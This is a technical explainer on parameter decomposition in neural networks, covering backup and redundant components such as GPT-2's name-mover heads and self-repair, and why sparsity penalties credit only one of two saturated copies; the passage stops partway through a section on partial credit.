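# Redundant backup components in neural networks and why sparsity-penalised decompositions credit only one of them

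## What are parameter decompositions and redundant components?

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights or parameters, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what algorithm those weights carry out. Parameter decomposition, one of its newer methods, writes the weights as a sum of small pieces. The goal is to find pieces such that only a few matter on any one input, so that a researcher can list the ones behind a given output.

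When a network can do the same job in two places, the components on a list can reproduce the network's output even if the list leaves out one of those places. Someone who used that list to erase a fact from the network, or to make sure that the network cannot do something, would miss the other place.

### Parts of a network, and what it means to remove one

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer in turn computes an update and adds it to that vector. Because layers add to the vector instead of overwriting it, two layers can contribute the same information.

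Most of what a transformer has learned is stored in its weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a table of numbers that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx, whose entries are weighted sums of the entries of x. Attention heads use such matrices to move information between positions. For each position, a head scores the positions it can draw on, turns the scores into proportions, and copies in information from those positions in those proportions. Its query and key matrices produce the scores, and its value and output matrices determine what gets copied. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers come between the attention layers and process each position separately, using two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them.

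The softmax turns scores into proportions. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to one. Transformers use it inside every attention head and again at the end, where it converts a score for each token in the vocabulary into a probability that this token comes next. It also saturates, meaning that once one score is far ahead, increasing its lead barely changes the result. With two candidate tokens, a lead of 10 points gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 99.995 per cent, and increasing the lead to 20 points adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

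Ablation means removing or weakening a component and running the network again to see what changes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes setting a component's output to zero, replacing it with noise, and replacing it with the output the component would have had on a slightly altered text. The choice matters because each replacement disturbs the rest of the network differently. A researcher can ablate a piece of a weight matrix by multiplying it by a number below one, which avoids having to pick a replacement output, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

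### Copies, backups and parts that add up

Two components A and B are redundant copies on a given input if ablating either one alone leaves the output nearly unchanged but ablating both does not. A researcher who ablates components one at a time will therefore see no reason to keep either A or B. Chen and colleagues describe this as an OR gate because the effect occurs as long as at least one input is present. They contrast it with an AND gate, where losing either input stops the effect, and an ADDER gate, where both inputs contribute and losing either one weakens the effect.

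Copies and additive parts can differ only in the size of their effect, as a softmax example shows. Suppose that components A and B both raise the score of the right token over its only rival. If each adds 10 points, the right token has a probability of almost exactly 100 per cent with both, 99.995 per cent with one, and 50 per cent with neither, so A and B are redundant. If each adds only 1 point, the probabilities are 88, 73 and 50 per cent, so both are needed. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, single out the saturated softmax, in an attention head or at the output, as a place where transformers could have redundancy. Because the difference between copies and additive parts is a matter of degree, any test for it needs a threshold for "nearly unchanged".

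In that example, both copies contribute on every run. A backup component is a redundant copy that does little until the primary component is removed, so ablating one component at a time is especially likely to miss it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that the known backup heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, rank near the bottom when researchers ablate heads one at a time, but near the top once the primary heads are removed.

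The three primary heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* copy a person's name to the end of a sentence, and eight other heads can stand in for them.

Researchers use the wider term self-repair for any partial recovery of the output that occurs because later components behave differently after an ablation. Self-repair does not prove that a second copy exists. In the same name-copying circuit, some heads lower the score of the right name even in the intact network, and they lower it less once the primary heads are ablated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes this opposition as always present in the intact network, which would make these heads counterweights rather than backups.

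The patterns below assume that the copies and the backup do the whole job.

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | In the intact network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two active copies | Little change | Little change | Output lost | Both contribute |
| Primary A, backup B | Little change | Little change | Output lost | A contributes, B hardly at all |
| Parts that add up | Output weaker | Output weaker | Output lost | Both contribute |
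| Parts that cancel | Output changes | Output changes | Little change | They push in opposite directions |

Researchers cannot distinguish two active copies from a primary and its backup by ablation alone, since the first two rows differ only in the last column. Cancelling parts are the reverse of redundant copies, because researchers can remove them together without changing the output, but not separately. Cancelling parts matter for the design of parameter decomposition, as the description of masks below will show.

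### How a parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq and colleagues set four aims for a decomposition. It should be parameter-faithful, meaning that the components sum to the network's actual weights. It should be minimal, needing as few components as possible on any one input. It should be mechanistically faithful, meaning that any subset of components that includes the needed ones is enough to produce the output. And each component should be simple, using as little computational machinery as possible. Without the last aim, a single component containing the whole network would be a valid decomposition.

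The work starts with one weight matrix, which the method writes as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + UₙVₙᵀ + Δ.

Each product UᵢVᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. Given an input x, it computes a single number, Vᵢᵀx, which measures how much of the direction Vᵢ is present in x. Its output is Uᵢ multiplied by that number.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, and the number of subcomponents may exceed the number of rows or columns. The method is designed to use few subcomponents on each input, though the total can be large. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe a toy network that compresses five input features, few of them present at once, into two dimensions. Two subcomponents would be enough to write down the compression matrix, but most inputs would need both. The decomposition finds five, one per feature, so an input with a single feature present needs only one.

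The residual component Δ is what remains of W after subtracting all the subcomponents, so the subcomponents and Δ add up exactly to W throughout training. Unlike a subcomponent, Δ can have any rank and so could contain complicated mechanisms. The method treats Δ as something the network should never depend on, and a separate loss term pushes its entries towards zero.

Next, the method estimates how important each subcomponent is on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) defines a subcomponent as causally unimportant on an input to the extent that one can ablate it without changing the output. Measuring this directly for every combination would take far too many runs, so a second neural network, the causal importance network, is trained to predict it. This network takes in the original network's internal activations and gives each subcomponent a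 score g between 0 and 1. It gives a score of 0 when it predicts that ablating the subcomponent, fully or partly, would not change the output, and a score of 1 when it predicts that ablating it even partly would. The residual component gets a score of 0 by definition.

This definition fits redundant copies badly. The network can do without one copy but not both, and separate scores for each subcomponent can't represent that. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account from the company behind the most recent version of the method, describes the causal importance network as predicting the minimum number of subcomponents that reproduce the behaviour. When two copies do the same job, that minimum includes only one of them, even if both contribute.

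To test the scores, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r between 0 and 1,

and runs the network with the masked matrix

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + … + mₙUₙVₙᵀ + m_Δ Δ.

When g is 1, the mask is 1 for any r, so the subcomponent stays at full strength. When g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. When g is 0.3, the mask can range from 0.3 to 1, and r = 0.5 gives 0.65. Setting every r to 1 restores the original weights exactly, while setting every r to 0 lowers each subcomponent's mask to its g and removes Δ.

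Always setting r to 0 would test only whether the credited subcomponents suffice. The cancelling pair, A and B, could then pass as unimportant, because they offset each other and switching both off leaves the output intact. Bushnaq and colleagues want both to count as important, since removing either one alone changes the output. They therefore require the output to stay intact under every permitted combination of masks, including partial ones.

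There are too many combinations to run them all, so the method tries only some of them. Stochastic masking draws each r uniformly at random between 0 and 1. One draw per training step worked about as well as several. Adversarial masking uses gradient ascent to search for the r values and the mask on Δ that most increase the reconstruction error. An unlimited search would be too strict, because it could add up tiny, accidental side effects of hundreds of unused subcomponents until they swamped the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit the search. During training, they carry one set of r values over from batch to batch and update it three times on each batch. When they evaluate the result, they use the same r values for all texts in a batch.

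The reconstruction error is usually the KL divergence between the masked network's predictions and the original network's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the causal importance network together to keep this error low.

Reconstruction error alone would leave the scores useless, since a causal importance network that gave every subcomponent a 1 would leave nearly all the weights in place and reconstruct the output almost perfectly. The sparsity penalty closes off that solution. For each input it adds

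Σ|g|ᵖ

over all subcomponents, multiplied by a coefficient that sets how much each unit of credit costs. The exponent p controls the price of partial credit. At p = 2, a score of 0.5 costs a quarter as much as a full score; at p = 0.4 it costs about three quarters as much, so the penalty comes closer to counting the subcomponents with any credit at all. Bushnaq and colleagues start training at 2, where optimisation is easier, and lower p steadily to 0.4. They found the coefficient to be among the most sensitive settings. Too high a value ruins the reconstruction, and too low a value leaves too many subcomponents in use at once.

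Their full loss has five terms:

L = ½ L(adversarial) + ½ L(stochastic) + β₁ L(sparsity) + β₂ L(frequency) + β₃ L(Δ).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors under adversarial and stochastic masking, and the last is the penalty on the size of Δ. The frequency term promotes simplicity by penalising one subcomponent that is important on half of all inputs slightly more than two that are each important on a quarter. This encourages training to separate unrelated jobs that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix. No term measures whether the credited subcomponents include everything able to do the job.

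### From attribution to adversarial masks

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the approach as attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. Each APD component spanned the whole network, so storing one took as much memory as storing the network itself. For every input, the method gave each component an attribution score, which estimated its influence using gradients. Gradients measure how the output responds to very small changes in the weights. The method then kept only the k components with the highest scores and trained them to reproduce the network's output. A component is "credited" in APD when its score is in the top k. In experiments on three kinds of toy model with known mechanisms, APD recovered those mechanisms up to a small error.

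Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) followed in June 2025. It used rank-one subcomponents, learned causal importance and random masks, but no adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues said they abandoned the older scheme because gradient attributions are often poor estimates of an ablation's effect, and because a researcher rarely knows in advance how many components an input should need. SPD also worked on toy models that APD could not handle.

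Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) introduced those in April 2026, along with the frequency term and an explicit Δ. VPD was the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues allotted 38,912 subcomponents to its 24 weight matrices, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. After training, about 10,000 had more than negligible average importance, and the network used an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

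Two later methods have been applied to larger models. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version decomposes only the parts of the network used on a chosen set of inputs and leaves the rest in Δ, which let them work on a 12-layer model. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) work on Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, but they decompose one matrix at a time, train the pieces to match that matrix's output, and omit VPD's ablation losses after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. They also report that VPD's pieces on a matrix from the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B were no more interpretable than chance on their test. This result comes from a rival group's run of VPD on a single matrix, but it is a reason not to assume that results from the four-layer model carry over to larger ones.

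### Where an uncredited copy goes

Suppose a network has two copies of a mechanism and the decomposition credits only one, as the sparsity penalty encourages when one is enough. The other copy is still in the network, and its weights must be somewhere in the decomposition, because parameter-faithfulness requires the subcomponents and Δ to add up to the original weights.

Uncredited copies can sit in subcomponents that score 0 on a given input but receive credit on others, where the first copy is absent or insufficient. They can also sit in subcomponents that never receive credit, or in Δ, which cannot receive it. Vigouroux and Sharkey worry most about Δ in their targeted version, because there it absorbs whatever the chosen inputs do not appear to need, and a copy that ends up in it can no longer be inspected separately. Deleting the credited copy from the original network would leave the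 other one working.

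## Do trained networks hold backup copies, and how do they arise?

Uncredited copies matter more if trained networks often contain them. Most of the evidence comes from ablation experiments published between 2022 and 2024, on models that are small or old by current standards. In these experiments, the output often persisted after researchers removed a component that seemed to produce it. The cause is less settled, and a more recent paper attributes much of the effect to opposition already present in the intact network.

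### The name-copying heads of GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. In one example, Mary and John visit a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates and measured the margin, which is the model's pre-softmax score for the right name minus its score for the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

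Three of the model's 144 attention heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), do most of the final copying. At the end of the sentence, these "name movers" attend mostly to the right name and copy it into the output. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues tested the three name movers by ablating them all at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name belongs in that position but keeps the information that a name belongs there. The margin fell by 5 per cent, whereas it would have collapsed if the three heads had been the only source of the answer.

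Wang and colleagues then searched the damaged network for heads that directly affected the output, and found that heads that had contributed slightly before the ablation had become the main contributors. They kept the eight with an effect above 2 per cent and no other known role, and called them backup name movers, though they describe the choice of eight as arbitrary. The two opposing heads had also weakened, and one of them, head 10.7, had begun to raise the right name's score.

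So the recovery came partly from heads that added support for the answer and partly from heads that opposed it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task to the two opposing heads. It also reports that the backup heads' mechanism is qualitatively different, since they have no large negative effect in the intact network and start to contribute after the ablation.

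*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the measurement in July 2026 on its own sentences, setting the heads' outputs to zero instead of to an average. The margin fell by 0.28 points from 2.57, or about 11 per cent. Removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The ratio would have been 1 if each component had contributed independently.

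In the same paper, the researchers tested whether the backups respond to any damage of similar size. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal harmed the task and in how much it disturbed the output. Removing those sets did not make the backups stand out from the other heads. The researchers also removed the name movers while keeping the outputs of the heads their method had identified as backups fixed at their values in the intact network. The margin dropped sharply, so the recovery depends on those heads changing their outputs.

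### Compensation in larger models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with output it had produced on other prompts.

Their analysis compares each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the leading token's score when the model's final matrix is applied directly to that output. The total effect is how far the score falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers run on the changed input. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers may depend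 on the missing output.

Later layers compensated for the ablated layer in two ways. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which lowered the leading token's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. Both responses were strongest when middle layers were ablated, and together they then restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

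The attention layers accounted for more of the response when an early layer was ablated. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers reducing their opposition, so that 70 per cent can't be attributed to backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from selected prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on one million tokens from its own training data, and replaced the output of each head in turn with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as

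self-repair = (change in the right token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head contributes 0.5 points and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, and so did heads in other model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clear mechanism was unlikely and identified two mechanisms that contribute.

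One of them involves no component taking over anything. Before a transformer reads its prediction off the final vector, a step called LayerNorm divides that vector by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains gets scaled up. When nothing else reacts, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

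Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and the 2 per cent rescaling "repairs" more than half of the loss.

Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so no component comes after the heads in the last layer, but some of those heads still showed self-repair. For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head mattered most, and on all of them with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

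The GPT-2 backups do not seem to result from this rescaling, because they stood out more clearly when *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the normalisation.

Rushing and Nanda's other mechanism, which they call anti-erasure, is a finer-grained version of the relaxing MLP layers in Chinchilla. Some neurons partly cancel what an earlier head wrote, and they stop when the head is gone. If a head adds 1 point and such a neuron subtracts 0.7, ablating the head lowers the total by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40 per cent of cases. The repairing neurons varied with the prompt. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

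### Standing counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* generalises the anti-erasure idea, proposing that counterweights are active before any ablation. An ordinary ablation cannot test this because it compares only two states. A backup that switches on when the primary fails and a component that responds in proportion to the primary's signal could look the same in both. The paper therefore varies the primary's signal in steps.

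The procedure starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Suppose the primary component has activation 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The paper measures any replacement value v by its dose,

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint of the two activations, here 3, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the prompt's own, here −2. Leaving the component at 4 is a dose of +1. Setting it to 3 is a dose of 0, which removes the distinction between true and false. Setting it to 2 is a dose of −1, which reverses the distinction. Setting it to 0, as zero ablation does, is a dose of −3. That goes far past removal, and a researcher who believes that zero means "off" would misread what follows.

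At each dose, the paper measures how much a later component r contributes to the right answer's margin, and fits a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what r contributes from other sources when the primary carries no signal, and the slope γ is its coupling to the primary. If the slope is negative, r contributes more as the primary's signal weakens, and the paper calls r a counterweight. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73 on true statements. According to the fitted line, it takes 1.06 points off the right answer in the intact model and 0.33 at dose 0, but adds 0.40 at dose −1. Comparing only the intact model with dose −1 would make the neuron look like a backup that had switched on.

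In four models with seven to nine billion parameters, 68 of 81 later components had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The paper chose its candidates for their links to words about truth and falsity, so these proportions are weak evidence about networks in general. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. A curve predicted them better, and the paper acknowledges that its test shows the response is smooth but not that it is linear. A smooth response is still evidence against a sudden switch.

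The paper then varied the signal of two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, in the name-copying task over 300 pairs of sentences, and measured the ten heads from the published circuit that lie in later layers. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues had already identified as opposing the right name. The next steepest was −0.13.

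We can learn more from this about some backup heads than others. The table lists the slopes next to Wang and colleagues' description of what each of their eight backups does in the intact network.

| Backup head | In the intact network | Slope in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | Not tested (same layer as the altered heads) |
| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | −0.004, indistinguishable from zero |
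| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | −0.012, indistinguishable from zero |
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | −0.018 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names equally | −0.018 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names equally | −0.084 |
| 11.2 | Mostly copies the repeated name | −0.127 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the repeated name | Not tested (same layer as the altered heads) |

Only four of Wang and colleagues' eight heads are confirmed counterweights in the paper's sense. The paper also lists a fifth head, 11.6, as a backup, but it is not one of the eight. The heads that most resemble name movers, and so are the strongest candidates for copies, have the smallest slopes or were not measured. This may be partly because the experiment left the third name mover, 10.0, intact, so the network had less to compensate for than in the original ablation.

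The term "counterweight" also covers heads that don't oppose the right answer in the intact network, because a negative slope means only that a head contributes more when the primary's signal drops. Head 10.0 is classed as a counterweight, although it is one of the three main heads that promote the right name. A head with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.1 would contribute nothing in the intact network and 0.1 points at dose 0, which matches the definition of a backup used here except that its onset is gradual.

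Relaxed opposition also cannot explain everything in the original experiment. Suppose a primary adds 3 points and a pure counterweight subtracts 2, with nothing else involved, so the margin is 1. Ablating the primary also ends the opposition, and the margin falls to 0. Rushing and Nanda's formula gives 2 points of self-repair, but the network no longer favours the right answer. In GPT-2 small, about 3.4 of the 3.56 points remained after the name movers were ablated, so something else was still raising "Mary" above "John" by that amount. The network therefore has a second source for the answer, whether other heads began doing this after the ablation or had done it all along while the opposing heads cancelled the surplus.

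The backups' high rank in *Conditional Co-Ablation* supports the same conclusion. The paper ranks heads by how much the size of their ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed, so a counterweight that merely stopped acting would rank low. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the method uses zero ablation, which can take the dose below 0 and make a counterweight support the answer.

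The counterweight account is most persuasive for the opposing heads of GPT-2, the late MLP layers of Chinchilla and the anti-erasure neurons, though *Every Ablation Is a Dose* ran its dose test only on the GPT-2 heads. The account does not rule out the LayerNorm effect. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses the paper audited, but those came from swapping an activation for its partner's value, which need not shorten the final vector as deletion does. The growth of attention layer 20 in Chinchilla remains untested. The paper states that nothing in its results rules out components that are silent in the intact network and become active only after an ablation.

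### Why training would produce copies

Training rewards a network for predicting well while it is intact. McGrath and colleagues point out that a model never loses a layer in normal use, so parameters that protect against such a loss look wasted.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. OpenAI used dropout to train GPT-2. DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout and without randomly skipping layers, and the model still repaired itself, which shows that dropout is unnecessary. McGrath and colleagues say that this result disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2, and none of these studies trained the same model with and without it. Randomly dropping layers during training can produce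 a backup, as researchers have shown in a toy model.

McGrath and colleagues instead suggested "natural dropout". If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component accidentally, training would favour networks that still work without it. They presented this as conjecture and did not test it.

A simpler explanation follows from how the loss is calculated. Suppose two heads add a and b points to the right token's lead over its only rival. The usual training loss is

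L = log(1 + e^−(a+b)),

and its gradient with respect to a is −1/(1 + e^(a+b)). The gradient with respect to b is exactly the same. Both heads are therefore under the same pressure to grow, even if one of them could do the whole job, and the loss contains nothing that would assign the job to a single head. The pressure fades as the combined lead increases. It is 0.5 when the lead is zero, 0.007 when the lead is 5 points, and 0.00005 when it is 10. A second head can keep growing until then. Real heads are more complicated, because each contribution is a product of several learned matrices. A head that is already partly formed then tends to grow faster, which would make the copies unequal.

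Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tracked duplicates like these as they formed. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it. They trained a two-layer transformer, without dropout, on sequences containing two labelled images followed by a third image from one of the same two classes. The labels were reassigned at random in every sequence, so the network could succeed only by finding the matching image and copying its label. For a while it guessed between the two labels. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent, as several of the eight heads in its second layer became induction heads.

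Ablating Head 3, the strongest of those eight heads, lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent, and ablating any other one made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then switched off every second-layer head but one. With only Head 3 on, the network reached about 98 per cent accuracy, and it did about as well with the other seven on and Head 3 off. Judged by accuracy, Head 3 and the group of seven are redundant copies of each other. Singh and colleagues warn that a researcher who removed heads one at a time would have dismissed most of them.

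Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network needed the duplicates in order to learn. They trained it eight more times from the same initial weights, each time with only one second-layer head switched on. Every head learned the task to near-perfect accuracy, so the duplicates were not necessary, but the full set learned faster than any head alone. Head 3 was the quickest to learn alone, which may be why it became the strongest in the full network. Head 1 was among the slowest alone but the second to emerge in the full network, and Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3 helped it develop.

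This is the best experimental evidence on how copies arise. It fits the gradient argument and supports the idea that copies exist because together they make the network more confident. Once one head gets 98 per cent of cases right, accuracy can hardly improve, but the loss continues to fall as the network becomes more confident in the right answer, so training still favours keeping the other heads. However, the network was small, with eight second-layer heads and a single task, so a spare head had nothing else to learn. In a language model, heads are needed for other tasks. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts, and that it was more likely that parts with different overall roles would overlap on a narrow task.

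Another proposal is that copies protect against interference. Networks appear to represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, which is known as superposition, and features that share dimensions interfere with one another. Suppose two components each contribute a signal s with independent noise of typical size σ. Their sum has signal 2s and noise of about 1.4σ, while doubling the output of one component would give the same signal with noise of 2σ. This advantage disappears if both copies pick up the same noise. McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as a suggested cause of the Hydra effect, but they did not test it, and the argument remains conjecture.

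None of this explains why GPT-2's backups do little until the name movers are gone, since in the gradient argument both heads contribute all the time. Rushing and Nanda offer an explanation they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many layers take the vector they receive as a draft of the answer and refine it. Several heads can copy a name. The earliest one to detect that a name is needed copies it, and probably also writes a signal that the name has been copied. If that head is ablated, the vector still indicates that a name is needed, and a later head copies the name.

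Rushing and Nanda have some experimental support for the hypothesis. The backup heads also move names on general text, so they are not used only as backups. When Rushing and Nanda fed them the vector that the name movers normally read, they began to copy names. Some heads also contributed less when their own output was added to their input, as one would expect if the output includes a "done" signal. But Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative, and they note as evidence against it that some circuits have specialised parts that later layers don't duplicate. Their experiments also used models that had finished training. Singh and colleagues followed active copies through training, but none of these studies did the same for a dormant backup.

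Rushing and Nanda add that, anecdotally, induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, although Singh and colleagues found duplicates of these heads. Both observations can be true because copies whose contributions simply add up do not change their behaviour when one of them is ablated. The score falls by the lost head's full contribution, so the self-repair formula gives zero, even when the remaining lead is large enough to leave the prediction almost unchanged.

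## Why does a sparsity penalty credit one copy and drop the other?

Training does not penalise a network for having a second copy, but crediting that copy in a parameter decomposition increases the sparsity penalty. The decomposition keeps the copy only if crediting it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. If the first copy already makes the network almost certain of the answer, crediting the second can hardly reduce the error any further.

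For this reason, Vigouroux and Sharkey expect the penalty to inactivate as many redundant mechanisms as possible. They argue this in words, and a small example can quantify it.

### A worked example with two copies

This example does not come from any of the papers. Components A and B are copies that each add s points to the score of the right token, which has one rival. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a lead of x points into a probability, so the intact network gives the right token a probability of σ(2s). Each copy is a single subcomponent that the decomposition either credits fully or switches off, so with k credited copies the probability is σ(ks).

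The reconstruction error is the KL divergence between the intact probability P = σ(2s) and the masked probability Q = σ(ks):

D(k) = P log(P/Q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Here λ is the penalty per credited copy (unrelated to the dose in the previous section), so the total loss is D(k) + kλ.

| Credited copies | Probability, s = 8 | Total loss, s = 8 | Probability, s = 2 | Total loss, s = 2 |
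|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.693 | 50% | 0.603 |
| One | 99.97% | 0.00033 + λ | 88.1% | 0.073 + λ |
| Two | 99.99999% | 2λ | 98.2% | 2λ |

For s = 8, crediting both copies gives the lowest loss only if 2λ is less than 0.00033 + λ, so λ must be below 0.00033. Crediting neither gives the lowest loss only if λ is above 0.693. Between those values, crediting exactly one copy gives the lowest loss. For s = 2, the corresponding range is 0.073 to 0.530.

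The same penalty can therefore lead to different results. At λ = 0.01, the total loss for the strong copies is 0.0103 with one credited and 0.02 with both, so the decomposition drops one. For the weak copies, the total loss is 0.083 with one credited and 0.02 with both, so it keeps both.

A and B are identical in this example, so they are equally important. Crediting one copy saves 0.693 nats, and then crediting the other saves only 0.00033 more, whichever copy comes first. The penalty is the same for each.

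### Why saturation makes a copy cheap to drop

The next table gives the savings from each credit for copies of different strengths. When λ lies between the two figures in a row, exactly one copy gets credit.

| Points per copy (s) | Saved by the first credit | Saved by the second credit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.026 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.067 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.073 | 7.3 |
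| 4 | 0.674 | 0.016 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.693 | 0.00033 | about 2,100 |

As the copies get stronger, the value of crediting the first one approaches log 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the loss from guessing between two tokens. The value of crediting the second falls roughly as e^−s, so each additional point per copy divides it by about 2.7. This happens because the probability saturates. Once one copy has raised it to 99.97 per cent, the other can add at most 0.03 percentage points.

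Crediting the second copy improves the fit most, by about 0.082 nats, when each copy adds roughly 1.5 points. So in this example, any penalty above 0.082 nats for crediting the second copy removes it, regardless of its strength. Dropping a very weak copy also loses little, but only because the copy barely affects the output.

Without saturation, the result is different. Suppose the network outputs the plain sum of the two contributions, each of size s, and the reconstruction error is the squared difference. Dropping one copy gives an error of s² and dropping both gives 4s², so crediting the first copy reduces the error by 3s² and crediting the second reduces it by another s². The ratio of these reductions is always 3, and dropping a stronger second copy adds more error, whereas with saturation it adds less. At s = 8, the penalty per credited copy would have to exceed 64 for the second copy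 to be dropped.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a network of roughly this kind in their paper on stochastic parameter decomposition. The network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It has only 50 neurons across two layers, and each function uses neurons in both. The decomposition recovered 100 components, one per function, each using neurons in both layers. They got similar results with 51 neurons across three layers. The penalty was active throughout but did not remove either layer's share of the work, which is expected when the output is a sum that needs both shares. This supports the contrast but does not test the thresholds, because they did not build a saturating version of the same network.

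The same calculation applies to more than two copies. Suppose that ten heads each add 2 points and λ is 0.001. Crediting a fourth head lowers the loss by 0.0021 nats, but crediting a fifth lowers it by only 0.0003, so the optimal list contains four heads. That list accounts for 8 points of the network's 20-point lead. In general, no more copies are credited once the credited heads produce a lead of about log(1/λ), which is 6.9 points here, however many copies remain.

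A backup component is even easier to drop than an active copy. Suppose A adds s points and B adds nothing while A is working. The intact probability is then σ(s), and crediting A alone reproduces it exactly. Crediting B as well does not improve the reconstruction, so any positive penalty removes B. If B compensates fully at every partial strength of A, crediting B alone reconstructs the output just as well, and the loss is the same whether the primary or its backup is credited.

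The same arithmetic applies inside an attention head, where two copies can both raise the score of the position the head should copy from. With s = 8, losing one copy moves less than a thousandth of the head's attention to other positions. The effect of this shift on the final output depends on what the head copies.

This assumes that uncredited copies are switched off completely. During training, random masks usually leave them partly on, and worst-case masks can take any permitted value.

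### Partial credit and the exponent p

Causal importance can take any value from 0 to 1, so the copies could also share the credit. The exponent p in the penalty |g|ᵖ determines whether sharing keeps the penalty low. The value of p doesn't affect the comparisons above, because a score of 1 adds λ to the loss at any p.

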